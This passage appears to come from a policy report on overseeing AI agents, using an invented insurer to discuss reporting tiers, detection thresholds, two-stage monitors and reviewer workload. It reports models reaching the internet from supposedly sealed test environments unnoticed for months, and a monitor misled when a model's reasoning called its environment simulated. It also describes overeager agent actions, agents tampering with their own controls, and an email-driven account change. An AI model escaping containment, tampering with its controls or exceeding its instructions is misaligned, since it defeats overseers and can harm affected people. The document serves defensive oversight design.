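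Rules for AI agents could borrow this separation between alerts and reports, but the comparison with trading fails in other ways. Trading programs all produce orders with a price, a quantity and a named investment, so one law can describe suspicious patterns for every firm. Agents send letters, edit files and approve claims, and a pattern that is suspicious in one company may be routine in another.

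Exchanges also see the orders that competing firms send them. Under a companion regulation on EUR-Lex, where trading venues must monitor in real time, their alerts should appear within five seconds. No outside party has an equivalent view of what an insurer's agents do. The bank sees the payments, but often only the policyholder sees a refusal letter. Investment firms also need a licence, so regulators know whom to inspect, whereas almost any company can start using an agent without telling anyone. An AI regulator would therefore depend more on operators' records than a financial regulator does.

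### Evidence from food and chemicals

Food companies have long written their own safety controls. In the 1990s, American regulators began requiring them to identify the points where contamination could occur, set a limit for each and record whether they stayed within it. This approach is called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). The company chooses the limits, much as the insurer chooses what its criteria will flag.

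Many companies did this badly. Coglianese and Lazer report that three years after the rules took effect for fish processors, most still had plans that did not comply. In 2000 and 2001, the US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations in 44. In 42 of those, the hazard analysis was incomplete. The department had inspectors in every plant it oversaw, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good.

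The food may still have become safer. Salmonella in meat and poultry fell by about 10% to 60% from its level before HACCP, depending on the product. These comparisons don't separate the effect of HACCP from other changes over the same years, and the department had also added its own limits on salmonella. At most, they suggest that poor plans combined with outside testing can be better than no plans.

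Lori Bennear, an environmental economist, provided a stronger test in 2007. Fourteen American states had adopted management-based rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. The rules required factories to review their production and plan ways to reduce risk, but didn't prescribe a technology or an emissions level. Bennear compared changes at regulated and unregulated factories, using data on just over 31,000 of them. Regulated factories cut their releases by about 30% more and took more steps to prevent pollution. The difference faded after about six years, perhaps because factories had by then made the cheap improvements.

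The states chose whether to adopt the rules, so they may have differed from other states in ways the study could not fully control for. The factories also reported their own releases. Bennear's later paper, *What Do We Really Know* (2008), examines how reporting thresholds limit what such data can show. A factory just below a threshold can disappear from the figures while still polluting. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of these programmes, found that closer monitoring by regulators could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether they could verify the reports.

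Bennear's result is good evidence that requiring companies to plan can change what they do, at least for a few years. It is weaker evidence about agents, because factories can weigh their chemicals and nobody has an equivalent measure for an agent's mistakes. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can produce good results, but that these are unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make the strategies the main way to protect the environment. Operators' own criteria likewise need to meet some minimum set by an outside body.

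### A two-tier scheme for the insurer

The external tier should be short, and it should describe events that any insurer could recognise whatever agents it used. A regulator might require a report when any of these events occurs (the figures are invented):

- An agent's error seriously harms someone's health or costs one person more than 5,000 euros.
- Errors with the same cause affect more than 500 people or cost them more than 100,000 euros in total.
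- An agent discloses the medical or financial details of more than 50 people to outsiders.
- An agent changes its own permissions, instructions or log without authorisation, or continues after a person has told it to stop, even if no harm follows.

These criteria would add to the statutory definitions of a serious incident. The insurer would report an event after a reviewer confirmed it or judged it likely. It would not report every flag, because authorities already receive more reports than they can use from banks that fear penalties for missed reports.

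The insurer writes the internal tier, which is longer. The regulator names four topics the tier must cover: payments, access to personal data, decisions against customers, and changes to the agents' controls. Inspectors can see the text of each criterion, its past versions, and how many flags it raised and problems reviewers confirmed. They can also see which criteria the insurer retired and why. The criteria stay confidential so that thieves can't plan around them.

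A small insurer may lack the staff to write its own list. For such companies, Ayres and Braithwaite suggest default rules that a company can replace if it persuades the regulator that its own rules are good enough. The regulator could publish a default list covering the four topics.

The insurer's eight criteria would then work as follows.

| Criterion | Who loses if the insurer misses the problem | Treatment |
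|---|---|---|
| 1. Payment limit | Mainly the insurer | Internal |
| 2. Changed bank account | The policyholder, and the insurer if it pays again | Internal, but likely to recur at other insurers |
| 3. Split payments | Mainly the insurer | Internal |
| 4. Shared payee | The insurer and its competitors | Internal, but likely to recur at other insurers |
| 5. Unrelated customer's file | The other customer | Internal; report a disclosure to outsiders affecting more than 50 people |
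| 6. Tampering with controls | Anyone the agent can affect | Report a successful change; keep a blocked attempt internal |
| 7. Unclear refusal | The policyholder | Internal; report a common fault affecting more than 500 people |
| 8. Unusual task | Depends on the cause | Internal |

Nearly all of the insurer's roughly 1,000 bad tasks a year would stay in the internal tier. The faulty release that underpaid 3,000 policyholders would produce one report, because the errors share a cause.

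#### Moving a recurring problem into the external tier

Each insurer would send the regulator an annual count of confirmed problems, with the number of people affected and the money lost. A problem would become a candidate for the external tier if at least three insurers confirmed it within a year and their combined cases would have been enough to require a report from a single company.

Suppose the agents at each of ten insurers send three payments a month to accounts that thieves have substituted for the policyholders' own. At 340 euros each, the 360 payments in a year total 122,400 euros, which is above the 100,000-euro limit, although each insurer lost only 12,240 euros. The regulator would draft a criterion, test it with volunteers for six months, and then adopt it or publish its reasons for declining. To keep the list short, an adopted criterion would expire after two years unless the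 regulator renewed it.

The rule has to count confirmed problems, since counting flags would penalise an insurer for using a sensitive detector. It also needs common labels, because if one insurer records "payee fraud" and another records "account error" for the same kind of problem, the regulator may never connect the cases. Coglianese and Lazer cite an audit which found that meat inspectors had recorded repeat violations inconsistently, partly because their department had never defined a repeat violation.

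#### When the tiers conflict

An internal criterion can be stricter than an external one, but the insurer must still report any event that meets an external criterion, even if a reviewer gives it severity 1.

Obeying the external rule could sometimes cause harm. Suppose the regulator requires an insurer to stop all its claims agents as soon as one of them tampers with its permissions, and one does so during a flood, while the agents are making emergency payments to displaced families. The insurer should stop the agents and have staff make the payments by hand. If it has too few staff, a senior manager could let the unaffected agents continue, with a person approving each payment. The manager would record the reason and tell the regulator by the next working day. The regulator would accept the exception or end it, and publish the decision so that other insurers know what to do.

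Two regulators can also make incompatible demands. Ayres and Braithwaite describe Australian meat plants where health officials wanted the floors washed often and safety officials wanted them dry because workers were carrying knives. Ayres and Braithwaite would let each plant propose its own solution, in consultation with its workers. If a financial regulator wants an insurer to keep records for a long time and a data-protection authority wants them deleted soon, the insurer could likewise propose a retention rule for both to approve.

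### Two objections

Critics can reasonably expect operators to define problems narrowly. The meat plants' incomplete hazard analyses show how easily a company can omit a danger from its own plan. Coglianese and Lazer add that the expertise that helps a company find hidden hazards also helps it conceal them. An insurer required to have a criterion for decisions against customers could comply with one that flags only unsigned letters.

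The external tier limits this, because an insurer must report a large enough harm even if none of its criteria flagged it. Inspectors can also compare insurers. If nine of them check whether refusal letters give a reason and the tenth does not, the tenth has to explain why. Inspectors can also compare an insurer's internal count with customer complaints, since a hundred complaints about unexplained refusals would be hard to reconcile with a count of zero. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest penalising a company more heavily for having no rule than for breaking one, which fits the calculation for refusal letters. These checks would not expose a small harm that every insurer overlooked and no customer noticed.

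The other objection is that operators will write less candid criteria if regulators can inspect them. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a company that thinks a study has a 10% chance of saving it $1 million, which makes the study worth $100,000 on average. If there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a problem the regulator will make the company spend $2 million to fix, the company would lose $100,000 on average, so it has a reason not to do the study. An insurer might similarly avoid a criterion that could reveal years of wrongful refusals.

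The US Food and Drug Administration faced this problem in 1978, when it required laboratories to have internal quality units. Companies argued that the units would stop writing frank reports if inspectors could read them. The agency agreed not to request the units' findings routinely, but its inspectors still checked that the units had working systems. Ayres and Braithwaite would keep the reports private only while managers followed the unit's advice. If managers ignored a violation, the unit would have to tell the regulator.

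The conditional version suits the insurer better, because permanent secrecy would also protect managers who read about a problem and did nothing. Inspectors would see the criteria and the counts, while reviewers' notes on individual claims would stay private unless managers refused to correct a confirmed problem. The regulator could also promise not to fine an insurer for a problem it found through its own criterion and promptly corrected. The insurer would still have to repay the policyholders, so it would have a financial reason to avoid writing a criterion that might uncover years of wrongful refusals. The regulator may itself have to write the minimum criterion for wrongful refusals.

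## Setting thresholds and avoiding over-flagging

Several of the insurer's criteria use thresholds. For example, the insurer holds a payment if the policyholder's bank account changed within the past 30 days. Extending the period to 60 days would catch more thieves, but it would also hold more payments to policyholders who have simply changed banks. Good tasks outnumber bad ones by about 5,000 to one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of the good ones can create more flags than reviewers can check carefully.

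### Why most flags are false

The share of flags that mark a real problem, called precision, depends on three rates. Prevalence, *p*, is the share of tasks with a real problem, which for the insurer is 20 in 100,000, or 0.02%. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of those bad tasks that the criteria flag. The false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of good tasks that they flag. Then:

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

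Suppose the insurer's criteria together flag 90% of bad tasks. A week's flags then depend on the false-positive rate as follows.

| False-positive rate | Real problems flagged | False flags | All flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 | 1,000 | 1,018 | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 18 | 100 | 118 | 15% |
| 0.018% | 18 | 18 | 36 | 50% |

If one task in 5,000 is bad, a detector that catches 90% of bad tasks and wrongly flags 1% of good ones is right in only about one of every 57 flags. A manager who hears just the 90% and 1% figures might expect most flags to be right. A flag is still very informative, since it multiplies the odds that a task is bad by *d*/*f*, which is 90. But those odds start at 1 to 4,999, so a flagged task is still probably good.

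Catching all 20 bad tasks instead of 18 would raise precision only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Cutting the false-positive rate by a factor of ten would raise it to 15%. A wave of fraud would also raise precision, because a larger share of the flagged tasks would be bad. The insurer should therefore revisit its thresholds when prevalence changes.

When a vendor quotes an error rate, it matters whether the rate is per action or per task. Each task has about ten actions, so if a detector wrongly flags 1% of actions and its errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, of good tasks at least once. That is about 9,600 tasks a week. The same reviewers also handle flags from the other criteria, and criterion 8, for unusual tasks, already produces about 100 flags a week.

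The insurer can easily estimate its false-positive rate by counting flags, because nearly all of them are false. The detection rate is much harder to estimate. At 90% detection, about 99,000 unflagged tasks would include two missed problems, and someone who read a random 1,000 of those tasks each week would find a missed problem about once a year on average.

### Filtering in two stages

An operator can run a light check on every task and a slower, more accurate one only on the tasks that the first check flags. This saves both computing and reviewers' time. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computing needed for one set of classifiers from 23% to about 1% by reserving the more intensive analysis for the small share of traffic that a light check had marked as risky.

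Suppose the insurer's first stage has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%, and the second stage has rates of 90% and 2% on whatever remains.

| | Bad tasks | Good tasks | Total | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 20 | 99,980 | 100,000 | 0.02% |
| After the first stage | 19 | 2,000 | 2,019 | 0.9% |
| After the second stage | 17 | 40 | 57 | 30% |

Neither stage is very accurate, but together they leave only 57 flags. This calculation assumes that the stages err independently, so that the second stage is as accurate on tasks the first has flagged as on tasks in general. That assumption is often false, because the same good tasks can mislead both stages. For example, almost any detector would rate a policyholder who has moved house, changed banks and made a large claim as suspicious. If the second stage wrongly flags 20% of the good tasks that reach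 it, the insurer gets 400 false flags and a precision of 4%. If it wrongly flags all of them, it removes none of the first stage's false flags.

Overlapping misses matter less for detection in this arrangement than when an operator runs two detectors side by side and flags a task if either one flags it. If the second stage would catch 90% of all bad tasks, the two stages together must catch between 85% and 90%, however their misses overlap. With independent errors, the side-by-side pair would miss only 0.5% of bad tasks, but it would miss 5% if the other detector also missed every bad task that the better one misses. The insurer can avoid assuming independence by measuring the second stage's error rates on tasks that the first stage has flagged.

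Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses a two-stage check of this kind to examine proposed actions before they run. The following error rates come from gu-log (2026), a third-party summary of Anthropic's evaluation.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Good actions wrongly flagged | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Bad actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
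| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Bad actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Anthropic explains that an overeager action is one where the model takes an initiative the user did not intend, such as deleting a branch of code after misreading an instruction. The second stage removed about 95% of the false flags, but it also discarded some correct ones. The 17% is based on only 52 real examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Even the lower false-positive rate of 0.4% would be too high for the insurer if it applied to claims work, because a million actions a week would give reviewers 4,000 flags.

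Anthropic also monitors how its own staff use agents. Its 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview describes a monitor that flags about 1% of the traffic it examines. A second stage discards 95% of those flags, and software summarises the rest. A researcher receives about 30 summaries a week. To test the second stage, staff planted five transcripts from an internal attack exercise in one day's traffic. It kept four, but five cases are too few to establish a detection rate.

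Two real incidents passed the first stage but did not reach the researchers. Anthropic thinks this was because it had tuned the second stage towards the most serious risks. It also regularly changed the second stage's filters without measuring what they now missed. An insurer could easily do the same, because a filter that removes another hundred false flags brings immediate relief, and nobody notices that it also removed one real problem.

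### The tasks no detector examines

A detection rate *d* applies only to the tasks a detector examines. If the insurer checks a share *k* of its tasks, its overall detection rate is at most *k* times *d*. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's monitors examined everything from some sources and 0.2% or less from others, and that the cyber incidents behind a higher risk rating all came from traffic sampled at 0.2%. Even with a perfect detector, an insurer that sampled 0.2% of its tasks would catch one bad task about every 25 weeks.

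Anthropic first searched for models that had reached the internet from supposedly sealed test environments when events at OpenAI prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the review began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected outside organisations when it published, and neither had noticed anything. A letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress notes that the April incident went undetected for about three months, and argues that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

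The first search had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic discovered in August while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which was earlier than the other three. Changing the threshold could not have revealed it, because the search had not included those transcripts.

The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, training runs and the logs of sub-agents. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for a second-stage review. Anthropic reports that this search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four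 models*, has the order wrong, since Anthropic knew of all four before this search.

Finding the same four incidents again shows that the filter works on similar cases. It is weaker evidence about other cases, because a transcript with no visible address would not have reached the second stage, and the search covered only one kind of failure. Still, it is much better evidence than the July search provided, because that search relied on an agent to navigate the material and left out transcripts without anyone knowing.

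Coverage alone would not have been enough for one of the incidents. When Anthropic later ran part of its usual monitoring on that transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. The model's written reasoning described the environment as simulated, and the monitor treated it as simulated too. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A second stage that reads the same reasoning might repeat the error, so at least one of the insurer's detectors should receive only the tool calls and their results.

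Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that, for tests like these, the company had generally run automated reviews only on a sample of transcripts after the fact. The Next Web observes that a company's duty to report an incident begins when it knows of the incident, and that the searches show how expensive it can be to find out. The insurer can reduce that expense by keeping a list of every place its agents run. It can check the list against records that don't come from its own logs, such as the model host's invoices, and investigate any agent that appears on an invoice but not in the logs.

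### When a flag is worth reviewing

A low precision does not by itself mean that the insurer is flagging too much. Suppose a reviewer can prevent harm *H* if a flagged problem is real, a review costs *C*, and the chance that the flag is real is *q*. The review is worth its cost when:

*qH* > *C*, or equivalently *q* > *C*/*H*

If a review costs 10 euros and can prevent 2,000 euros of harm, the threshold for review is a 0.5% chance that the flag is correct. The insurer should therefore review even a flag that is 99% likely to be false.

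The rule also allows a comparison between the schemes above. The weekly figures below assume that reviewers recognise every real problem they see.

| Scheme | Flags | Real problems | Cost of review | Harm avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only (95%, 2%) | 2,019 | 19 | €20,200 | €38,000 | €17,800 |
| One stage (90%, 1%) | 1,018 | 18 | €10,200 | €36,000 | €25,800 |
| One stage (90%, 0.1%) | 118 | 18 | €1,200 | €36,000 | €34,800 |
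| Two stages | 57 | 17.1 | €600 | €34,200 | €33,600 |

All four schemes are worth running, including the first, where more than 99% of flags are false. The two-stage filter produces the fewest flags, but the scheme with 118 flags is better because it prevents another 1,800 euros of harm for about 600 euros more in reviews.

However, averages can hide flags that aren't worth reviewing. Suppose 600 of the 1,018 flags come from one criterion and include only two real problems. Each of those flags has a 0.33% chance of being real, which is below the threshold. Dropping that criterion would save 6,000 euros in reviews and allow 4,000 euros of harm. The other 418 flags include 16 real problems, so they are well worth reviewing. The insurer should apply the rule to each criterion, or to each range of scores if a detector gives scores, before applying it to the total.

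The threshold should also vary with the stakes. For the 340-euro freezer claim, a reviewer can save at most the payment, so the threshold is 10/340, or 2.9%. For a 9,000-euro payment it is 0.11%. Only the harm that a review can still prevent counts. If a payment has already gone out and the bank can recover only half of it, the avoidable harm halves and the threshold doubles. Holding a payment also makes honest policyholders wait longer for their money. If the insurer values that delay at 5 euros, the threshold for a 2,000-euro harm rises from 0.5% to 0.75%.

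Some harms are hard to price. The insurer can estimate the loss from a stolen payment, but it has no obvious figure for the harm of a stranger reading a policyholder's medical letter. The insurer can still choose a figure, record who chose it and check how the threshold changes when the figure doubles. If it counts only its own losses, it will set the threshold for unclear refusal letters far too high, because the harm falls on the policyholder.

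The rule also assumes that another careful review is always available for 10 euros. Over-flagging starts when that assumption fails. Suppose the insurer's team can examine 300 flags a week. If 1,018 arrive and the team picks at random, it will find about 5 of the 18 real problems. With only 118 flags, it could examine them all and find 18. A team with too many flags can do better by first reviewing those likely to prevent the most harm per minute of work. It could also hire more people, which would probably pay for itself, based on the table. But if it tries to read all 1,018 flags in the time it needs for 300, the reviews get worse, and adding a sensitive criterion can reduce the number of problems it finds.

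### Alert overload in security teams and hospitals

Network security teams have had this problem for years. The average organisation in a 2026 Ponemon Institute survey received 4,330 security alerts a day and investigated 37% of them with a team of seven, according to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026). That is about 230 investigations per person per day, or roughly two minutes each in an eight-hour day, unless software did much of the work. Crogl, which sells such software, paid for the survey. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) similarly reports more than 3,000 alerts a day, with nearly half uninvestigated in many organisations, and cites a 2025 survey in which two-thirds of teams could not keep pace.

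These figures show that teams leave alerts unread, which can do harm because the unread ones are not always the least important. When thieves broke into the American retailer Target's systems in 2013, security software raised an alarm and staff passed it to the company's security centre, which took no action.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners about why so many alerts are false, then carried out a qualitative study with 21. The practitioners said most false positives were "benign triggers", where the software correctly detected an event that had a legitimate explanation. The insurer's flags for changed bank details are mostly like this. Detecting the change more accurately wouldn't help, since the change did happen. The insurer needs information that identifies the innocent cases, such as a record that the policyholder had already confirmed the new account by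 phone. The study is small, though, and depends on what practitioners remembered and chose to mention. Yang, Chen and colleagues note in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* that the impact of excessive alerts is still poorly understood in quantitative terms.

Experiments can separate the effect of rarity from the effect of a heavy workload. Dutt and colleagues trained two groups on simulated alarms, of which 52% were real for one group and 12% for the other, then tested both on the same kind of set, in which 32% were real. The group trained on rarer attacks caught fewer attacks in the test and raised more false alarms, according to *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023). That paper's own experiment compared people who judged alarms of which 50% were false with people for whom 86% were false. The second group worked more slowly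 and was less often correct when it judged an alarm to be an attack, but it did not catch a significantly smaller share of the real attacks. Some loss of precision is unavoidable when real attacks are rarer, so this result is a milder warning than the survey figures. Neither experiment tested a share of false alarms as high as the insurer's 98%.

Hospitals provide better evidence about behaviour because researchers can compare an alarm with the patient's condition and with what the staff did next. Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in a San Francisco hospital's intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients, and audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms for irregular heartbeats and judged 89% of them false.

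Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) used about 210 hours of video to study nurses' responses to alarms at a children's hospital. Of the alarms assessed, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly when they had been exposed to more alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours. The study was observational, so some of the delay may have come from other work on busy shifts. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to on-screen reminders. Clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit, and even less likely when reminders were repeated.

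Like a nurse hearing alarms, a reviewer at the insurer learns from experience that nearly every flag is false, though the nurse may also be treating one patient when another's alarm sounds. Something similar may have happened at Anthropic, where software flagged faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. The company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use longer than they should have been. Anthropic has not said whether the reviewers were overloaded.

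Security companies often respond to overload by adding software that sorts, ranks or groups the alerts. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) cites research that calls such tools "end of pipe" solutions, because they deal with excess alerts only after they have been generated. The same research attributes much of the workload to rules that are not specific enough. The insurer should therefore try to improve a noisy criterion before it buys software to sort the flags. If a repair firm keeps triggering the shared-payee criterion, adding that firm to the approved list permanently stops those flags. Grouping is still useful where several flags have one cause. For example, when a claim is split into three payments, the reviewer needs one flag with all three attached.

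An operator can also let software make more of the decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that its automatic checker blocked the same share of actions however long a session lasted. This suggests that the checker is not affected by fatigue as people are, but does not show that it blocks the right actions.

### Why penalties can produce too many reports

Over-flagging inside a company wastes the company's time. When a law punishes missed reports, companies can over-report and waste the authorities' time too. Banks already do this, according to economist Előd Takáts's model in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011).

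In the model, a bank watches its customers' transactions and sees how suspicious each one looks. The government sees only the bank's reports, which it uses to decide what to investigate. If the bank fails to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering, it pays a fine. If it files a needless report, it pays only the cost of filing. Roughly, the bank reports whenever the chance of laundering times the expected fine exceeds that cost. A higher fine therefore leads it to report transactions that look less suspicious. If the fine is high enough, the bank reports everything, and the government knows no more about where to look than if the bank had reported nothing.

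The same could happen with agents. Suppose the insurer's criteria raise 1,018 flags a week, a review costs 10 euros and a report to the regulator costs 20. Reviewing first and reporting only confirmed problems costs about 10.30 euros per flag, while reporting every flag without review costs 20. But suppose reviewers miss 5% of the real problems they examine, and the insurer expects a fine for each one missed. With a fine of 2,000 euros, reviewing first costs about 12 euros per flag, so the insurer still does it. Once the fine exceeds roughly 11,000 euros, reporting everything becomes cheaper. At 40,000 euros, for example, reviewing first costs about 46 euros per flag.

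If ten such insurers report every flag, the regulator receives about 10,000 reports a week, of which 180 are real. A regulator that can read 500 of them will find about nine real problems. If the insurers reviewed the flags first, the regulator would receive about 170 reports, nearly all of them real, and could read every one.

Takáts found American data consistent with his model. As enforcement became stricter, banks filed many more reports, but prosecutions for money laundering fell. Other changes in the same period could also explain this, so the model's logic is more convincing than the correlation. The number of reports has kept growing. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects them, received about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 financial year, or more than 12,000 a day.

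It is less clear how many of these reports are useful. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, studied 19 banks' records for 2017. The banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious-activity reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4% of the reports. The institute had a reason to publish a low figure, since banks want lighter duties. The figure also would not include cases where investigators searched the reports without telling the bank. In a 2020 study by the US Government Accountability Office, 72% of the law-enforcement staff surveyed at six federal agencies said they had used reports filed under the same law, which also covers large cash transactions. The collection as a whole may therefore be valuable even if most reports lead to no visible action. An old report about a small payment can become important when the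 same name turns up in a new case.

That is a reasonable argument for letting a regulator collect some weak signals about agents, provided the regulator can search them. The argument is weaker for unreviewed flags. A bank's report contains names and accounts that investigators can match with other cases, but a flag for an unusually long task is of little use to anyone outside the insurer.

American authorities have started to reduce the pressure to report defensively. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 told the Treasury to look for ways to streamline the reports and to give banks more information about how useful they are. In October 2025 FinCEN and the federal banking regulators clarified that banks don't have to document a decision not to file a report. They also said that a cash transaction near the $10,000 threshold for automatic reporting doesn't require a suspicious-activity report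 unless the bank has a reason to be suspicious. These changes reduce the work involved in not filing, but the penalty for missing a real case remains, so a cautious bank may still prefer to file.

Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report. A fee would discourage companies from sending weak reports, but it would also discourage the voluntary reports of near-misses that American agencies want from AI companies. Lower fines seem to conflict with Coglianese and Lazer's calculation, in which an insurer needs a large expected penalty before it will look for faulty refusal letters. The regulator can resolve this conflict by imposing the large penalty for having no working criterion or leaving flags unreviewed, because an insurer can't avoid that penalty by sending more reports. For a reviewer's honest miss, the regulator could impose a much smaller penalty, close to the harm that a report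 would have prevented.

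## Reviewing the flagged actions

Reviewers decide what happens to a flagged action and record their reasons. If the flag marks a real problem, they also arrange a remedy and look for a way to keep the problem from recurring. The insurer's reviewers have to work quickly because a held payment keeps someone waiting for money. They also have to stay alert even though most of the flags they see are false.

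### One payment from flag to remedy

A policyholder claims 4,200 euros for damage from a burst pipe, and the agent asks the bank to pay her. Someone changed her bank account twelve days earlier, so criterion 2 flags the payment at severity 3 and the harness holds it. (This case is invented, like the insurer's other figures.)

Reviewers should consider severity and reversibility when deciding which flags to take first. Severity includes legal as well as financial harm. Partnership on AI counts communications that could create legal liability as high-stakes, so a letter that wrongly admits fault belongs near the top of the queue. Holding an action keeps it reversible. While the harness holds the 4,200 euros, no thief can take them, and a delay in review only makes the policyholder wait longer. If another payment went to a suspicious account an hour ago, reviewers should look at that one first,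 because the bank's chance of recovering the money is falling.

The hold should let other claims continue but block every way of paying this one, or the agent may issue a voucher instead. It also needs a time limit. If nobody has decided by the end of the next working day, the case goes to a supervisor. The payment should not go out automatically when time runs out.

A claims handler opens the case. Her screen shows the old and new account numbers, the date of the change, what prompted it, and any other claims paid into the new account. The agent's explanation appears only after she has entered a provisional judgment, so that it doesn't influence her.

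The explanation is "new details confirmed by policyholder". The log shows that an agent changed the account after reading an email from an address the insurer had never seen. The mail server has no reply to that email, and the phone system has no record of a call. The handler calls the policyholder on her old number and learns that she has not changed banks.

The handler can release the payment, correct it, refuse it, or mark the case as undecided and pass it on. Without the last option, a handler who can't decide has to guess, and when the queue is long, the easiest guess is to release the payment. In this case, she corrects the account and records what she checked.

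A fraud investigator also reads the case because it looks like theft. He sees the same evidence but not the handler's verdict, since he might otherwise just agree with it. The insurer requires a second reader for suspected crimes, risks to health and losses above 5,000 euros. A second reader also checks one in twenty of the payments and letters that handlers release, because nothing else would reveal a wrong release. If 1,018 flags arrive in a week, these checks add about 50 reviews, or eight hours of work.

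The insurer restores the old account and pays the policyholder. It then searches the log for other changes prompted by emails from the same address and finds one. A different handler had released a 600-euro payment to the new account the week before, after reading the same kind of note from the agent. The insurer asks the bank to recall the money and pays the second customer whether or not the recall succeeds.

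Finally, the insurer changes the system. It no longer lets the agent change bank details on the basis of an email, and it rewrites the instructions for criterion 2 so that a handler can't accept a note of confirmation without a matching entry in the phone system. It tests the new instructions on old logs, as it would any change to a criterion.

### Approval before the action or review after it

IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, published a toolkit for supervising AI in capital markets on 25 May 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in Capital Markets* (2026) describes the toolkit as non-binding. It includes the question of whether a person would notice a problem and be able to fix it before any harm occurred, and it distinguishes four levels of human involvement. The definitions below follow a summary on Mondaq, and the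 examples come from the insurer.

| Level | What the AI system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-control | Recommend only; a person uses the recommendation or ignores it | The agent suggests how to settle a disputed injury claim |
| Human-in-the-loop | Act only if a person approves | A payment above 5,000 euros, or one to a changed account |
| Human-on-the-loop | Act unless a person objects | A routine letter that goes out after two hours if no handler stops it |
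| Human-out-of-the-loop | Act without human involvement | Reading receipts and updating the claim file |

Human-in-the-loop review holds an action until a reviewer approves it, while human-on-the-loop review lets the action proceed unless a reviewer objects. If reviewers fall behind, an honest policyholder waits for a payment that needs approval, and a letter that only an objection would stop goes out before anyone has checked it. The insurer should therefore use human-on-the-loop review only for actions it can undo, and should not record silence as approval.

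The levels do not distinguish an action that nobody ever examines from one that a reviewer reads the next day. The insurer's severity 1 and 2 flags let the agent continue, so they fall under human-out-of-the-loop even though a person will look at the task. The Mills Review, a report on AI in retail finance that the board of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) commissioned, has a scale that fits these cases better. At the last of its five levels, "human as observer", AI carries out approved actions and logs them for human review, according to Mondaq's *The Mills Review*.

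Most agents in British finance seem to leave decisions to people. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports on a Bank of England and FCA survey published in October 2026. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. These firms do not represent the whole sector.

### Who reviews, and who may stop the agent

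Claims handlers are the natural first reviewers of a held payment because they know the policies and can decide within minutes. They are less suitable when the agent's error would benefit the insurer. For example, a handler whose team has a target for total payouts has a reason to accept a doubtful refusal letter. Someone outside the claims department who reports to a different manager should review those letters.

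An outside reviewer is more independent but slower, and depends on the access the company grants. After its models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic signed an agreement with the evaluator METR for an independent investigation. METR can read transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may give it confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. An urgent claim such as a burst pipe can't wait that long, but an insurer could use a similar arrangement after a serious failure, or have an auditor re-examine a sample of closed cases every quarter.

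An AI reviewer can read each flag before a person does. At the insurer, it could collect the email, the phone records and the account history, which would save the handler much of her ten minutes. Letting it close flags is riskier, since no person would see what it dismissed. A sensible limit is to let it close flags at severity 1, with people checking a sample, and to let only a person release a held payment. The reviewer should also use a different model from the agent's, because two copies of one model may misread an email in the same way. Palmer argues in *The red flag for AI?* that review by a genuinely different model can match or exceed the benefit of human review without the delay, but he offers no measurements.

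Every reviewer should be able to stop a task without asking anyone. Stopping all the agents has larger consequences, because 100,000 tasks a week would fall to the staff, so the insurer names a duty manager who can do it at any hour. The security team can do it too. A mistaken restart can repeat the harm, which is worse than the delay from a mistaken stop, so restarting should require two people, one of them from outside the claims department. The agents also need to stop in a safe state. An agent that stops between updating the claim file and paying the bank leaves a claim that looks settled but isn't, so the harness should list every unfinished task.

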